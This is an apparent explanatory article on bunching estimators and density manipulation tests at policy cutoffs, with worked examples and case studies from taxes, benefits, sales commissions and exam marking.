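| Self-employed | 0.81 | 0.69 to 1.18 | 0.61 or more | 0.75 |
| Self-employed, married | 0.77 | 0.56 or more | 0.48 or more | 0.55 |
| Self-employed, not married | 0.84 | 0.78 to 0.94 | 0.73 to 1.11 | 0.81 |

The steepest slope in the visible parts of the histograms was no more than 0.5, so that is a reasonable starting point for M, though it is still a guess about the part nobody can see. The guess hardly matters for unmarried self-employed people, whose elasticity is probably near 0.8. For married self-employed people, the data can't rule out a very high elasticity even at the lower slope limit.

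The married and unmarried groups also show why the amount of bunching is a poor guide to how strongly people respond. Bunching was about six times as large among unmarried self-employed people as among married ones. But the straight-line estimate of their elasticity was only 9% higher, because the method accounts for how many people were already near the kink. Under the censored regression, their estimated elasticity was 46% higher.

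The uncertainty can matter for policy. In Saez's formula for the best top tax rate, an elasticity of 0.77 implies a rate of 37%, while 0.48 implies 48%.

The last column uses a censored regression to draw on more information about each taxpayer. In this kind of regression, some people's true values are hidden but known to lie within a certain range. Here the hidden values are the bunchers' preferred incomes, which the regression predicts from other facts on the tax return, such as whether the person was married, received a pension or gave to charity. This requires assuming that these facts predict ability in the same way for bunchers as for everyone else. The version in the table also assumes that abilities follow a mixture of bell curves whose centres depend on those facts.

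This assumption is fairly flexible, because a mixture of bell curves can take many shapes. In one simulation, the method estimated an elasticity of 1.008 when the true value was 1, even though abilities among people with the same characteristics didn't follow a bell curve. On the real data, the estimate varied more with how much of the data was used. With all the data for married self-employed people, it was 0.30, but the fitted curve matched the histogram poorly. Using only the quarter of the data closest to the kink improved the fit and raised the estimate to 0.55. A good fit makes the estimate more believable, but only if the assumed family of curves also holds inside the gap.

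Every method in the table also requires the bunching to be exactly at the kink, but the actual bunching was spread over an interval around $8,580. Bertanha and colleagues therefore first removed the spread by fitting a seventh-order polynomial to the cumulative distribution, leaving out incomes within $1,500 of the kink. They acknowledge that another way of removing the spread could give different elasticities, and the ranges in the table don't include that uncertainty.

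Goff uses a shape restriction that doesn't need a number such as M. Let F be the share of people who earn less than a given income. The restriction, called bi-log-concavity, is that the logarithms of F and of 1 − F both curve downwards as income rises. This limits the slope of the density f to

−f²/(1 − F) ≤ slope ≤ f²/F

so the density can't rise or fall too quickly compared with the number of people on either side. Many familiar distributions satisfy it, including the normal, the uniform and the exponential. The usual models of income, the log-normal and the Pareto, satisfy it on a logarithmic scale. Goff also allows people to have different elasticities, and estimates the average among those who bunch.

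For parents of two or more children, whose kink was at $12,060, the straight-line method gave an elasticity of 0.12, while the shape restriction gave a range from 0.10 to 0.24. For those with self-employment income, the straight-line estimate was 0.53 and the range was 0.27 to 0.58, which widens to 0.09 to 0.82 after allowing for sampling error. These results aren't directly comparable with those for parents of one child, who faced a different kink, but in both cases the single estimate left out a lot of uncertainty.

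The upper limits also depend on how much people's responses differ. The ranges above assume that the tax change wouldn't move people into or out of the band of income ranks that bunches. If responses could instead vary by up to $4,000 among people with the same income, the upper limit for the self-employed group would rise from 0.58 to 0.91, while the lower limit would stay the same.

An advantage of this restriction is that an economist can partly check it on people who didn't face the cutoff. The Earned Income Tax Credit began in 1975, so Goff tested the restriction on incomes from 1974 and found no significant violation. Incomes in 1974 don't have to equal the counterfactual for later years, only to be related to it in a roughly linear way. (A developer who can train a second model without a gate has a more direct check.)

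Goff then tested the restriction on data from 27 published bunching papers. For the logarithm of the running variable, the test rejected it in 12 of them, but many violations were small, and the test is sensitive to minor irregularities in large samples. It rejected the restriction in three of the 11 applications concerning individuals' income, earnings or wealth. One of these three used the Pakistani tax records, where the histogram may be jagged because people tend to report round numbers. The restriction therefore seems reasonable for most income data, though less so for house prices or charitable gifts.

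### When hardly anyone bunches

The gap at a small kink is narrow, so the unseen density can't change much within it, but a small kink also attracts few people. Huang shows that an economist can't avoid both the density problem and the shortage of people at once.

Let d be the change in the logarithm of the share of extra income that people keep, and n the number of taxpayers in the sample. If nobody would be exactly at the cutoff without the kink, then even with the best possible method the worst-case error in the elasticity is roughly proportional to

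1/√(nd) + d^s

where s, between 0 and 1, describes how smooth the density is. The first term is sampling error, which falls as the kink gets larger and more people bunch. The second is the uncertainty about the unseen density, which grows with the width of the gap. With s = 1, even a government that could choose the ideal size of kink for each sample would need eight times as many taxpayers to halve the error.

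The conventional confidence interval also fails when few people bunch. If the expected number of bunchers is two, about one sample in seven will contain none by chance. The estimated elasticity and its standard error are then both zero, so the interval contains only zero and excludes the true value. In Huang's simulations, 95% confidence intervals contained the true elasticity in only 85% to 87% of samples when about two bunchers were expected. When the expected number was 0.2, most samples had no bunchers, and the intervals contained the true elasticity in only 17% to 19% of samples. With about 25 expected bunchers and a symmetrical counterfactual density, the share was close to 95%.

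Huang's alternative uses exact probability limits for the number of people at the cutoff, and adds an allowance for how much the density could change across the gap. In the main simulations, its intervals contained the true elasticity at least 99.5% of the time, but they were very wide. The simulations allowed elasticities from 0.1 to 2, and with two expected bunchers the average interval covered more than 1.8 of that 1.9 range. This width is probably fair, since two people provide little information about an elasticity. With about 717 expected bunchers among 20,000 people, the average interval length was 0.39, when the true elasticity was 0.6.

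These results assume that everyone who bunches is exactly at the cutoff, so they don't apply directly to the South African data, where the bunching is spread out.

### How much a spike can prove

A sharp spike at a kink is strong evidence that people respond to the kink. If the elasticity were zero, nobody would move, so the spike would exist even without the kink. The conclusion therefore requires only that the density would otherwise have been smooth at that income.

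A spike at a cutoff does not always show that people responded to the tax, because they may report a round number for unrelated reasons. In one of Huang's simulations, about 502 of 5,000 people were at the cutoff, but only about two of them were there because of the kink. An economist can therefore learn very little about the response from a large spike without knowing accurately how many people would have been there anyway.

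If the spike is due to the kink, we can also put a minimum on the size of the response under a mild assumption, which is that the counterfactual density is falling at the kink. It usually is when the cutoff is well above typical incomes. Goff shows that the average response among bunchers is then at least B/(2f), where B is the number who bunch and f is the density just below the kink. If the density were flat, the bunchers would have been spread evenly over a range of B/f above the kink, so on average they would have earned B/(2f) more than they do now. If it is falling, they must have come from further away on average.

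At the invented kink, 1,550 people bunch and the density just below is about 930 people per 1,000 of income, so the average response is at least about 830, which implies an elasticity of at least about 0.12, half the estimate of 0.25. This minimum holds even if people have different elasticities. There is no similar maximum, because the density could drop very low just above the kink, and the bunchers could then have come from almost any distance.

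## How do manipulation tests detect sorting at a cutoff, and what misleads them?

A bunching estimate depends on the counterfactual density across the whole range of incomes that people gave up. A manipulation test assumes only that this density would not have jumped at the cutoff. That weaker assumption is enough to detect sorting at the cutoff, but not to measure how far people moved or how strongly they respond to incentives.

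### Why sorting spoils a comparison

A regression discontinuity comparison can be biased if people choose their side of the cutoff. McCrary simulated this with 50,000 workers and a training programme open only to those earning 14 or less. The training had no effect on average, though it helped some workers and harmed others. Many workers who would gain from it went part-time to get under the limit, so those just under 14 were disproportionately people whom the training helped. Comparing them with workers just above 14 would have made the training look effective. Researchers with real data can't observe who stands to gain, but they can look for sorting by plotting incomes, whose density dropped sharply at 14 in the simulation.

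### Comparing two bins

The simplest test compares the number of observations in two equally wide bins, one on each side of the cutoff. Suppose there are 80 in the bin below and 120 in the bin above. The density jump is the logarithm of the ratio between the densities, so the estimate is

ln(120/80) = 0.41

with a standard error of

√(1/80 + 1/120) = 0.14

The estimate is 2.8 standard errors from zero. If an observation were equally likely to fall in either bin, a gap at least this large in either direction would occur in about one in 200 samples. A researcher can also skip the logarithm and treat the 200 observations as fair coin tosses, which gives about a 0.6% chance of a split at least as uneven as 80 to 120.

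Both calculations mistakenly treat any difference between the bins as a jump. If the density rises smoothly by 10% from one bin to the next, the upper bin holds more observations even though nothing happens at the cutoff. Narrower bins reduce this error but contain fewer observations. *Testing Continuity of a Density via g-order statistics in the Regression Discontinuity Design* (2018) proposes counting only a chosen number of observations nearest the cutoff. If the density is continuous, about half of them should be on each side, however steep the density is further away.

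### Fitting the density on each side

McCrary's test allows for a slope. It starts with a histogram that has many narrow bins and a bin edge exactly at the cutoff, so that no bin mixes the two sides. The researcher then fits a straight line to the heights of the bars on each side separately, using only bars within a distance h of the cutoff. This distance is the bandwidth. Bars next to the cutoff count most, and the weight falls steadily to zero at distance h. Extending the two lines to the cutoff gives two estimates of the density there, f₋ from below and f₊ from above. The estimated jump and its standard error are

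θ = ln f₊ − ln f₋

SE = √[(24/5) · (1/(nh)) · (1/f₊ + 1/f₋)]

where n is the number of observations. The researcher divides θ by its standard error and compares the result with a normal distribution, as in the two-bin test.

Suppose the density is flat on each side of the cutoff, with 80 observations within one bandwidth below it and 120 within one bandwidth above. The jump is still 0.41, but the standard error is now 0.32, so the estimate is 1.3 standard errors from zero. The two-bin test had a smaller standard error, 0.14, because it assumed there was no slope, while McCrary's test has to estimate a slope on each side from the same data. To bring the standard error back down to 0.14, the bandwidth would have to be 4.8 times as wide, and a straight line would have to fit the density on each side over that whole range.

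The bandwidth therefore matters a great deal, but the bin width hardly matters if the bandwidth is more than about ten times as large. McCrary recommends choosing the bandwidth by looking at the histogram, with an automatic rule as a guide, and suggests halving the automatic choice to reduce bias. In his simulations, tests that should have raised a false alarm 5% of the time did so in about 4% to 7% of samples. This held for samples of only 1,000 and for a two-humped density with the cutoff near the dip.

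*Simple Local Polynomial Density Estimators* (Cattaneo, Jansson and Ma, 2019) estimates the density without bins. It starts from the cumulative distribution, the share of observations at or below each value, which a researcher can calculate without choosing any settings. The slope of the cumulative distribution at any point is the density, so a jump in the density is a kink in the cumulative distribution. The method fits a curve, usually a quadratic, to the cumulative distribution on each side of the cutoff and measures each curve's slope at the cutoff. The test statistic is the difference between the slopes, after scaling each by the share of observations on its side, divided by the standard error of that difference. The only width left to choose is the bandwidth, and the paper provides an automatic rule for choosing it.

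The two methods can disagree about the same data. Fitzgerald (2024), in *Manipulation Tests in Regression Discontinuity Design*, applied both to 45 running variables from published political science papers, using the default bandwidths. McCrary's test found a statistically significant jump in 38% of them. The newer test found one in 16% with a lower-order polynomial and in 11% with a higher-order one. In each version, the newer test also estimated a density of zero or less for one of the 45 variables, which is impossible for a real density. The result of a single test may therefore partly reflect its settings.

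### Scores that come in steps

Many running variables take only certain values, such as whole marks in an exam or votes in a small election. If the pass mark is 50, the density just above it has no clear meaning, because nobody can score 50.3. Frandsen (2017), in *Party Bias in Union Representation Elections*, warns that conventional tests can perform poorly on such data and proposes a test based on the number of observations exactly at the cutoff.

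Suppose the pass mark is 50, and 70 students score 49, 130 score 50 and 100 score 51. If these three counts would lie on a straight line without sorting, we would expect a third of the 300 students, or 100, to score 50, with a standard deviation of about 8. The actual count of 130 is 3.7 standard deviations too high.

The test assumes a straight line, but a distribution might naturally peak at 50. Frandsen's software for the test, *rddisttest*, lets the user set a limit on how sharply the distribution may bend. The default is zero, which means a straight line. If the limit is too low, the test flags a natural peak as sorting, and if it is too high, the test misses real sorting. The test works best when people land exactly on the cutoff. If the 30 students who left 49 had spread out, so that the numbers were 70, 110 and 120, the number at 50 would be only 1.2 standard deviations too high.

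Rosenman and Rajkumar (2019) suggest in *Optimized Partial Identification Bounds for Regression Discontinuity Designs with Manipulation* that Frandsen's test may be preferable when a running variable takes only a moderate number of values. Exam marks out of 100 would probably qualify, but incomes to the nearest dollar are close enough to continuous for the usual tests.

A newer proposed test for such data borrows from Benford's law, which says that in many real-world numbers the first digit is 1 about 30% of the time, 2 about 18%, and 9 only about 5%. Investigators use departures from these shares to look for fraud. Cerqueti and Ventura (2026), in *Manipulation testing based on Benford's Law for discrete scores*, use the nine shares to divide the observations on each side of the cutoff into bands, rather than to examine digits. The band nearest the cutoff gets 30% of the observations, the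 next gets 18%, and so on. They then keep only the nearest band on each side and divide it the same way, repeating this until too few observations remain to match the shares well. Finally, they check whether the bands on the two sides are mirror images.

Cerqueti and Ventura present this method as a way to remove the researcher's choices and as an addition to tests like McCrary's. It fixes the width of the window, but someone still has to decide how closely the data must match Benford's shares. It is also unclear why a law about digits should be the right way to divide scores whose digits need not follow it. And because the method scales each side to its own total, it compares shapes more than heights. If 80 observations were spread evenly below the cutoff and 120 just as evenly above it, the bands would have the same widths on both sides, and the mirror images would match.

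### Several scores, and jumps of different sizes

Some programmes require people to pass several cutoffs. If a scholarship requires a minimum mark in both language and mathematics, a student who has failed mathematics gains nothing by narrowly passing language. *Manipulation Test for Multidimensional RDD* (Crippa, 2024) therefore tests the language marks only among students who passed mathematics, and the mathematics marks only among students who passed language. It then squares the two test statistics, adds them and compares the sum with a chi-square distribution. For example, statistics of 1.5 and 2.2 give a sum of 7.1, which exceeds the 5% critical value of 6.0 for two scores.

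*Manipulation Testing in Boundary Discontinuity Designs* (2026) treats the cutoffs as one boundary on a map of all the scores. Without sorting, about half of the observations closest to the boundary should be on each side, along every stretch of it. An excess on one side of a single stretch can therefore reveal sorting even if the other stretches look normal.

A single average jump can also hide large differences between groups. *Density Discontinuity Regression* (Tokdar, Sen and colleagues, 2025) studies shareholder votes on proposals by company managers, which pass narrowly much more often than they fail narrowly. Comparing how often proposals pass at different kinds of company, using only votes within ten percentage points of a majority, can misidentify which managers are responsible. If the density for one kind of company rises more steeply around 50%, a larger share of its votes in that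 window will be passes even if its jump is no larger. This bias grows in proportion to the width of the window.

Their Bayesian method estimates the slope and the jump together. It models the density near the cutoff as a smooth curve multiplied by a jump, lets both vary with the company and the proposal, and rules out jumps in the direction managers wouldn't want. The jump was larger when Institutional Shareholder Services, which advises shareholders how to vote, opposed the managers. It was also larger at bigger companies, and smaller where many financial analysts followed the company. The simple method had found slightly smaller jumps for opposed proposals and bigger companies, though neither difference was significant. For opposed proposals at large companies with few analysts, the estimated density just above a majority could be more than 20 times the density just below. These figures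 depend on the smooth curve having roughly the right shape, but only near the cutoff.

### Jumps without sorting

The counts of 80 and 120 can arise even if nobody tries to reach the cutoff. Suppose a survey asks people how many hours they worked, and the cutoff is 50. 100 people actually worked 45 to 49 hours and another 100 worked 50 to 54, but a fifth of each group rounds the answer to 50. Rounding moves 20 people from the lower bin to the upper one, while the 20 who round in the upper bin stay there, so the survey records 80 and 120.

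This clustering on favoured numbers is called heaping, and *McCrary Density Test*, a set of course notes, lists it among the things to rule out. Heaping is a particular danger here because governments and schools like round cutoffs for the same reason that people like round answers. Language models that score answers may also give certain numbers more often than others. One check is to run the test at 40 and 60, where no rule changes. If similar jumps appear there, rounding probably explains the one at 50. Heaping can also conceal sorting. If people wanted to be below 50, the 20 who rounded up would cancel out 20 who had deliberately moved down.

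Missing records can also create a jump in the density at a cutoff. Suppose there are 120 people in the bin on each side, but the agency has no file on a third of those who narrowly missed the cutoff. A researcher will count 80 people on that side and 120 on the other. Nobody has changed their score, so the jump falsely suggests sorting. Comparing outcomes across the cutoff may still be unfair, because the people without files may differ from those with them. The density test can't distinguish missing records from sorting, but a count of the original applications could.

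A jump can also appear if people stop trying once they pass. Suppose 8,000 students take an exam with a pass mark of 50, and their marks are spread evenly from 0 to 100. Those who fail retake it once, and their second mark doesn't depend on their first. The school keeps each student's better mark.

After the first attempt, about 80 students have marks between 49 and 50, and another 80 have marks between 50 and 51. The 80 who passed don't retake the exam. Of the 4,000 who failed, about 40 score between 50 and 51 on the second attempt, which brings the number in the upper bin to 120. About half of the 80 students in the lower bin improve their marks and leave it, and about 40 students with lower first marks replace them. The school's records therefore show 80 students just below the pass mark and 120 just above it, although no student aimed for 50 and no examiner marked generously.

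Hait (2026), in *Maximum Scores and Treatment Feedback in Regression Discontinuity Designs*, analyses a related problem in hospitals. Some hospitals calculate a risk score for each patient repeatedly and alert staff when it passes a cutoff. The alert changes the patient's care, and the care changes later scores. A researcher who uses each patient's highest score as the running variable can then find a jump that nobody caused on purpose. In Hait's simplest model, each patient has two independent scores spread evenly from −1 to 1, and the cutoff is 0. If an alert after the first score lowers the second by k, the density of the higher score is

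1/2 just below the cutoff, and (2 + k)/4 just above it.

With k = 0, there is no jump. With k = 1, the density just above the cutoff is 1.5 times the density just below, exactly as in the exam. This happens because such a large reduction prevents anyone who has had an alert from scoring above the cutoff the second time, so a first score just above the cutoff remains that patient's maximum.

A narrower bandwidth doesn't help here, because the jump is real. The remedy is to use the first score, which no alert has affected yet. In the exam example, the first marks would show 80 students on each side.

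A regression discontinuity study can still be valid when deliberate changes to scores cause a jump in density at the cutoff. McCrary imagines teachers who add marks for some students who narrowly failed, to keep summer school classes small. If the teachers choose those students at random, the density of scores jumps at the pass mark, but the students on either side remain comparable.

### Sorting without a jump

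A manipulation test can also fail to detect a strong response to a cutoff, for example when people can't control their scores precisely. A student who wants a scholarship can study harder, but can't choose an exact combination of grades and test scores. By contrast, one American employment law applies only to firms with at least 15 employees, and an employer can avoid it by stopping hiring at exactly 14.

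McCrary builds on an argument from the economist David Lee's 2008 study of American elections. If luck affects everyone's score, then each kind of person is about as likely to end up just above the cutoff as just below it. The density of scores is continuous for each kind of person, so it is continuous for the whole population. People just above and just below the cutoff can still be compared fairly, because luck decided which side they ended up on.

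For example, suppose 1,000 students would average 45 marks if there were no pass mark, with luck moving their marks up or down by a standard deviation of 5. A pass mark of 50 leads them to study until their average is 53, which raises the share who pass from 16% to 73%. But about 62 students score between 49 and 50, and about 70 between 50 and 51. That difference comes from the slope of a smooth curve, so even a perfect manipulation test would find no jump.

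That result is good news for a researcher studying the effect of passing, but it would badly mislead someone who wants to know whether the pass mark changed how much students work. That person would do better to compare the whole distribution with marks from a year without a pass mark.

McCrary's two applications show the same contrast between precise and imprecise control. He found no significant jump at zero in the distribution of the Democratic margin of victory in contested elections to the House of Representatives from 1900 to 1990. Candidates try hard to win, but they can't control exactly how many votes they get. He found strong evidence of manipulation in votes by the House's own members from 1857 to 2004. Members vote publicly and meet repeatedly, so they can make credible promises to trade votes.

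The test can also miss sorting when people cross the cutoff in both directions. In another of McCrary's examples, summer school helps half of the students and harms the other half equally, and only those who fail an exam have to attend. Teachers lower the marks of some students who would benefit and raise the marks of an equal number who would be harmed. The density doesn't change, but the students who attend are now the ones who benefit. A researcher would conclude that summer school works, even though its average effect is zero.

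Opposite flows can happen in practice. In American union elections, Frandsen found evidence of manipulation in favour of employers when Republicans controlled the board that oversees the elections, and in favour of unions otherwise. If he had pooled all the elections, the two might have partly cancelled out. In the hospital model, an alert might lower some patients' later scores and raise others'. Hait gives an example in which these effects balance and the density is continuous, yet a treatment that reduces patients' risk by four percentage points appears to increase it by one.

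McCrary says that the test may not be informative unless everyone who manipulates their score moves it in the same direction. This is plausible when everyone wants to be on the same side of the cutoff, as with a scholarship. *Manipulation-Robust Regression Discontinuity Designs* (Ishihara and Sawada, 2020) also concludes that the test can detect harmful manipulation only under an extra assumption about how people manipulate. Researchers can't tell from the running variable alone whether such an assumption holds.

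Small samples are the most common reason these tests miss sorting. If the bins held 8 and 12 observations instead of 80 and 120, the density jump would still be 0.41, but only 0.9 standard errors from zero. When the true density ratio is 1.5, the two-bin test finds a significant jump about one time in seven with 20 observations and about four times in five with 200.

### How to show that a jump is small

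Researchers often conclude from a non-significant manipulation test that nobody sorted. Fitzgerald objects that this rewards weak evidence. The test assumes there is no jump in density at the cutoff unless the data clearly show one, so a researcher who wants to find no jump has a better chance with a smaller sample or a narrower bandwidth.

An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The researcher first decides how large a jump would still be negligible, then assumes that the real jump is larger than that, and looks for evidence against this assumption. Fitzgerald's version uses McCrary's estimate and standard error. If the largest negligible density ratio is ε, the researcher concludes that the jump is negligible only if the whole interval

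θ ± 1.645 · SE

lies between −ln ε and ln ε. This is a 90% confidence interval, and it gives an error rate of 5% because the real jump can be too large in only one direction at a time.

The table applies this rule to pairs of bins, using the simple standard error from the two-bin test. The largest ratio counted as negligible is 1.5, so the interval for the density ratio has to lie between 0.67 and 1.5.

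| Below | Above | Standard errors from zero | Interval for the density ratio | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 0.48 to 2.09 | Too little data |
| 100 | 100 | 0 | 0.79 to 1.26 | Any jump is negligible |
| 90 | 110 | 1.4 | 0.97 to 1.54 | Too little data |
| 80 | 120 | 2.8 | 1.18 to 1.90 | A jump, possibly a large one |
| 10,000 | 10,500 | 3.5 | 1.03 to 1.07 | A jump, but a negligible one |

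The usual test finds no significant jump in any of the first three rows, but only the counts of 100 and 100 are good evidence that any jump is small. In the last row, which has more than 20,000 observations, an increase of 5% is highly significant, so a researcher who looked only at significance might make the opposite mistake and abandon a good study.

The result depends on the choice of ε. Fitzgerald suggests asking independent experts what ratio they would consider negligible in the setting being studied, which at least keeps the researcher from choosing it after seeing the data. For his own survey he used 1.5, reasoning that it matches what social scientists usually call a small effect and that most people would find a larger jump worrying.

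The survey covered the 45 running variables mentioned above, from 36 papers in three leading political science journals. For 44% of the variables, he could not rule out an upward jump of more than 50% or an equivalent downward one. To bring that share below 5%, he would have had to treat a 350% increase as negligible. Many of these failures probably reflect a shortage of observations near the cutoff rather than sorting, because nearly three quarters of the variables were vote shares, which are usually hard to control precisely, but the papers' readers can't tell which failures those are.

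The interval is also too narrow if the observations aren't independent. For example, if one generous examiner marked 50 of the scripts near the cutoff, those scripts provide less evidence than 50 scripts marked by different examiners. Fitzgerald added a bootstrap for such data in a 2025 version of the paper. This kind of bootstrap resamples whole groups, here all the scripts marked by one examiner, so the interval reflects how much the groups differ.

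## What have people and organisations done at real cutoffs?

Taxpayers, teachers, sales staff and public officials all bunch at cutoffs. Some change what they do to get there, while others change only what they report. A histogram looks much the same either way, so the most informative studies add a second kind of evidence, such as an employer's records or a change in the rules.

### Which taxpayers respond

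In American tax returns, Saez found clear bunching at the first kink of the Earned Income Tax Credit and some at the income where people start to owe tax, but none at any other kink. All the bunching at the tax credit kink came from self-employed people, who mostly report their own income, whereas employers report their workers' wages to the tax authority. Saez showed that a simple model of tax evasion could explain the pattern. His elasticity estimates of about 0.8 for self-employed parents may therefore partly measure how easily people can adjust a tax return.

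Pakistan's tax notches gave people a much stronger incentive to adjust their incomes, but most of those who should have responded still didn't. Kleven and Waseem used about a million tax returns a year from 2006 to 2008 to count the people who stayed in dominated regions, the income ranges where earning less would have left them with more money.

| | Self-employed | Wage earners |
|---|---|---|
| Reported a whole number of thousands | almost 60% | about 8% |
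| Failed to respond in dominated regions | 50% to 80% | about 90% |
| Response at most notches, corrected for friction | 5% to 15% of income | 2% to 5% of income |
| Elasticity at most notches | 0.05 to 0.3 | about 0.05 or less |

The self-employed bunched far more than wage earners, mainly because friction held back fewer of them. The two groups' elasticities differed little by comparison. Much of the friction seems to have been ignorance of the tax schedule. People who had filed a return before were less likely to be in a dominated region, and those who made the mistake one year tended to repeat it. Waseem also found that the share of people making this mistake fell slowly over time.

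The first row of the table matters because the notches were at round incomes, which people without proper accounts often report anyway. Kleven and Waseem therefore measured the spikes at round incomes that had no notch, such as 250,000, and subtracted a similar amount from the spikes at the notches. They also allowed for some numbers being rounder than others. For example, 240,000 a year is exactly 20,000 a month, so more people report it than 230,000.

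A cutoff can also have more than one rule. When the 2008 reform removed the notches, a little bunching remained at 500,000. Many wage earners below that income didn't have to file a return, so some people probably stayed below it to avoid the paperwork.

### Mistaking a kink for a notch

The American Social Security Earnings Test temporarily reduces the pensions of people who claim early and keep working. In 2019, claimants under 66 lost one dollar of benefits for every two dollars they earned above $17,640. Someone with a monthly benefit of $1,000 who earned $23,640 lost $3,000 that year, or three months of benefits. This is a weak kink because the government later raises the person's monthly benefit, in this case by about $16.50, and on average the increase roughly makes up for the loss. Claimants even have a small reason to earn slightly more than $17,640, because losing any part of a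 month's benefit brings the full increase for that month.

Gelber, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Misperceptions of Nonlinear Budget Sets*, studied tax data on all American residents with a Social Security number who were born between 1939 and 1954. Nearly all the bunching was just below the exempt amount. The bunching was below it even at ages when the density of earnings was almost flat, so having more people at lower incomes can't fully explain the pattern. The same was true of people who had earned much more than the exempt amount before the earnings test applied to them. If they were cutting back for ordinary reasons, they should mostly have stopped just above it.

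The researchers' explanation is "spotlighting", the mistaken assumption that the rate on the next dollar applies to every dollar. Someone who makes this mistake would think that earning $17,641 costs them about $8,820 in benefits, when it costs 50 cents, so they respond as if the kink were a notch. Gelber and colleagues also found a small drop in employment among people who would have wanted to earn just over the exempt amount. A kink shouldn't cause this drop if people understand it, but it could happen if people believe there is a notch and some who can't reduce their hours stop working instead.

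Some people in Pakistan seem to have made the same mistake after the 2008 reform replaced notches with kinks. The little bunching at the new kinks was below them, and about 20% of the people who should have used the kinked schedule calculated their tax with the notched one. This is weaker evidence than the American data because there was so little bunching.

If people respond to a kink as though it were a notch, the formula for kinks will overestimate the elasticity, as it would at a real notch.

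### Sales targets

Kuhn and Yu (2021), in *Kinks as Goals*, studied 103 menswear shops in China during 2016. Each shop's staff earned commission as a team, at a rate that rose with the shop's monthly sales. Each shop's monthly target was its sales in the same month of the previous year.

| Monthly sales | Commission rate | Label on the pay slip |
|---|---|---|
| Below T | basic rate | Standard |
| T to 1.3T | 1.5 times the basic rate | Good |
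| 1.3T to 1.6T | 1.8 times | Excellent |
| Above 1.6T | twice | Superb |

Reaching T also brought each team member about $19, or 3.5% of average monthly pay, so T was a notch. The other two thresholds were kinks, but unlike at an ordinary tax kink, extra sales paid more above them than below. A team near one of these kinks should either push well past it or not make the extra effort, so the standard model predicts that unusually few teams will finish near these kinks.

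Kuhn and Yu tested this with 34,863 daily sales totals, concentrating on the last day of each month. It would be hard to test by fitting a curve to monthly sales, because the shops produced at most about 1,200 monthly totals and sales rose and fell sharply with weekends and holidays. By the morning of the last day, a team's earlier sales determine how much more it needs to sell to reach a threshold, and that amount varies from shop to shop and month to month. On earlier days, a team that falls short can still catch up later, so those days provide a comparison.

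Suppose a team needs to sell $1,150 on the last day of the month to reach a kink. On ordinary days, similar teams sell between $1,100 and $1,199 about 4% of the time. On last days when they need sales in that range to reach a kink, they do so 10% of the time, six percentage points more. But last-day sales may differ for other reasons. If teams with no threshold within reach also sell that amount more often on last days, 5% of the time instead of 4%, then one of the six points is not due to the kink, and the other five are the kink's estimated effect.

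Kuhn and Yu call this a difference-in-density-differences estimator. They apply it to every range of daily sales, allowing each shop its own usual distribution and controlling for day of the week and holidays. They treat a threshold as within reach if the team needs less than three typical days' sales to get there. The method doesn't require a smooth curve drawn through the cutoff, and it can show changes in the distribution both near the cutoff and far from it. But it assumes that teams with and without a threshold within reach would otherwise have had similar last days.

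Teams bunched strongly at T, as the standard model predicts, and also at the two kinks, where the model predicts no bunching. Average sales were higher on last days when a threshold was within reach. These shops had practically no way to move sales from one day to another, so the staff were probably working harder.

Kuhn and Yu think that the teams adopted the kinks as shared goals. In interviews, staff and managers said that team leaders often encouraged their teams to reach a threshold when it was close, and the firm didn't base promotions or dismissals on the thresholds. The evidence comes from one company, and a team encouraged by its leader may behave differently from a person working alone. Still, people can evidently bunch at a cutoff for the satisfaction of reaching it.

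### Changing the record

Pakistani companies normally pay tax of 35% of their profits or 0.5% of their turnover, whichever is higher. The two taxes are equal when profits are 1.43% of turnover. Below that level, a company gains nothing by exaggerating its costs, because its tax depends only on its sales. Companies that would otherwise have exaggerated their costs enough to report profits below 1.43% of turnover therefore exaggerate less, and many report close to 1.43%.

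Waseem found a sharp spike there in company tax returns from 2006 to 2010. It disappeared in 2008, when the government suspended the turnover tax for a year, and moved to 2.86% in 2010, when the government doubled the turnover tax rate. The spike was larger among small companies and those selling to the public, which can usually evade tax more easily.

A real change in production is very unlikely to explain the bunching, because a 0.5% tax on turnover barely affects the incentive to produce. The elasticity of output would have to be between 15 and 133 to account for it. If companies changed only their reports, hidden profits would have to change by about 15% to 67% of taxable profits, depending on the group of companies and the year, which is large but believable in a country where evasion is common.

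Pakistani wage earners seem to have responded to tax notches mostly by changing their actual earnings. Kleven and Waseem compared workers' taxable income, which also reflects deductions and other income, with the wages their employers reported. Employer-reported wages showed about two thirds as much bunching as taxable income, so about two thirds of the response was probably a change in actual earnings. Some employers may have helped their workers misreport wages, which would make that share smaller.

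Officials can also falsify the running variable on other people's behalf. From 1994 to 2003, Colombian municipalities interviewed poor households and gave each family a score from 0, the poorest, to 100. In towns and cities, a score of 47 or below qualified a family for subsidised health insurance. Camacho and Conover (2010), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, examined the records of about 18 million people. Until the government gave local officials the scoring formula, sometime after July 1997, the distribution of scores showed no clear jump at the cutoff. From 1998, scores just above 47 were much less common than scores at or just below it, and the gap grew over the following years.

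A change in the economy might have affected the distribution of scores, so Camacho and Conover calculated the same score from national household surveys in 1993, 1997 and 2003. Nobody could qualify for benefits by answering these surveys, and the resulting scores had a smooth distribution.

In the interview records, most scores matched the recorded answers, so whoever falsified them had usually changed the answers rather than the total. About 415,000 people had answers suspiciously similar to those of others in the same municipality and month. Of these, 97% scored below 47, compared with about half of the people in the 1993 survey. In one municipality, officials recorded interviews with about 45,000 people on a single day, all of whom scored 31.

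A manipulation test at 47 would miss those 45,000 people, because officials had moved them well past the cutoff. When someone invents the answers, a score of 31 may be no harder to produce than a score of 46. Sharp bunching is more likely when going further past the cutoff requires a sacrifice, such as a taxpayer giving up income, or when a large change would look suspicious.

Teachers in New York mostly made small changes to exam scores. Students had to pass state exams, called Regents exams, in five subjects to graduate from high school. The main cutoffs were 55 and 65 out of 100, and teachers usually marked their own school's exams. Andrews (2016) reports that students were five times as likely to score 65 as 64 in English, and 14 times as likely in history.

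In *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation*, Dee, Dobbie and colleagues analysed 1.6 million exams from the school years 2003–04 to 2009–10. They counted only each student's first attempt in a subject, because retakes alone can create a jump in the number of scores at the cutoff. Students couldn't have aimed for exactly 65, the cutoff, because only the markers had the charts for converting raw marks into final scores.

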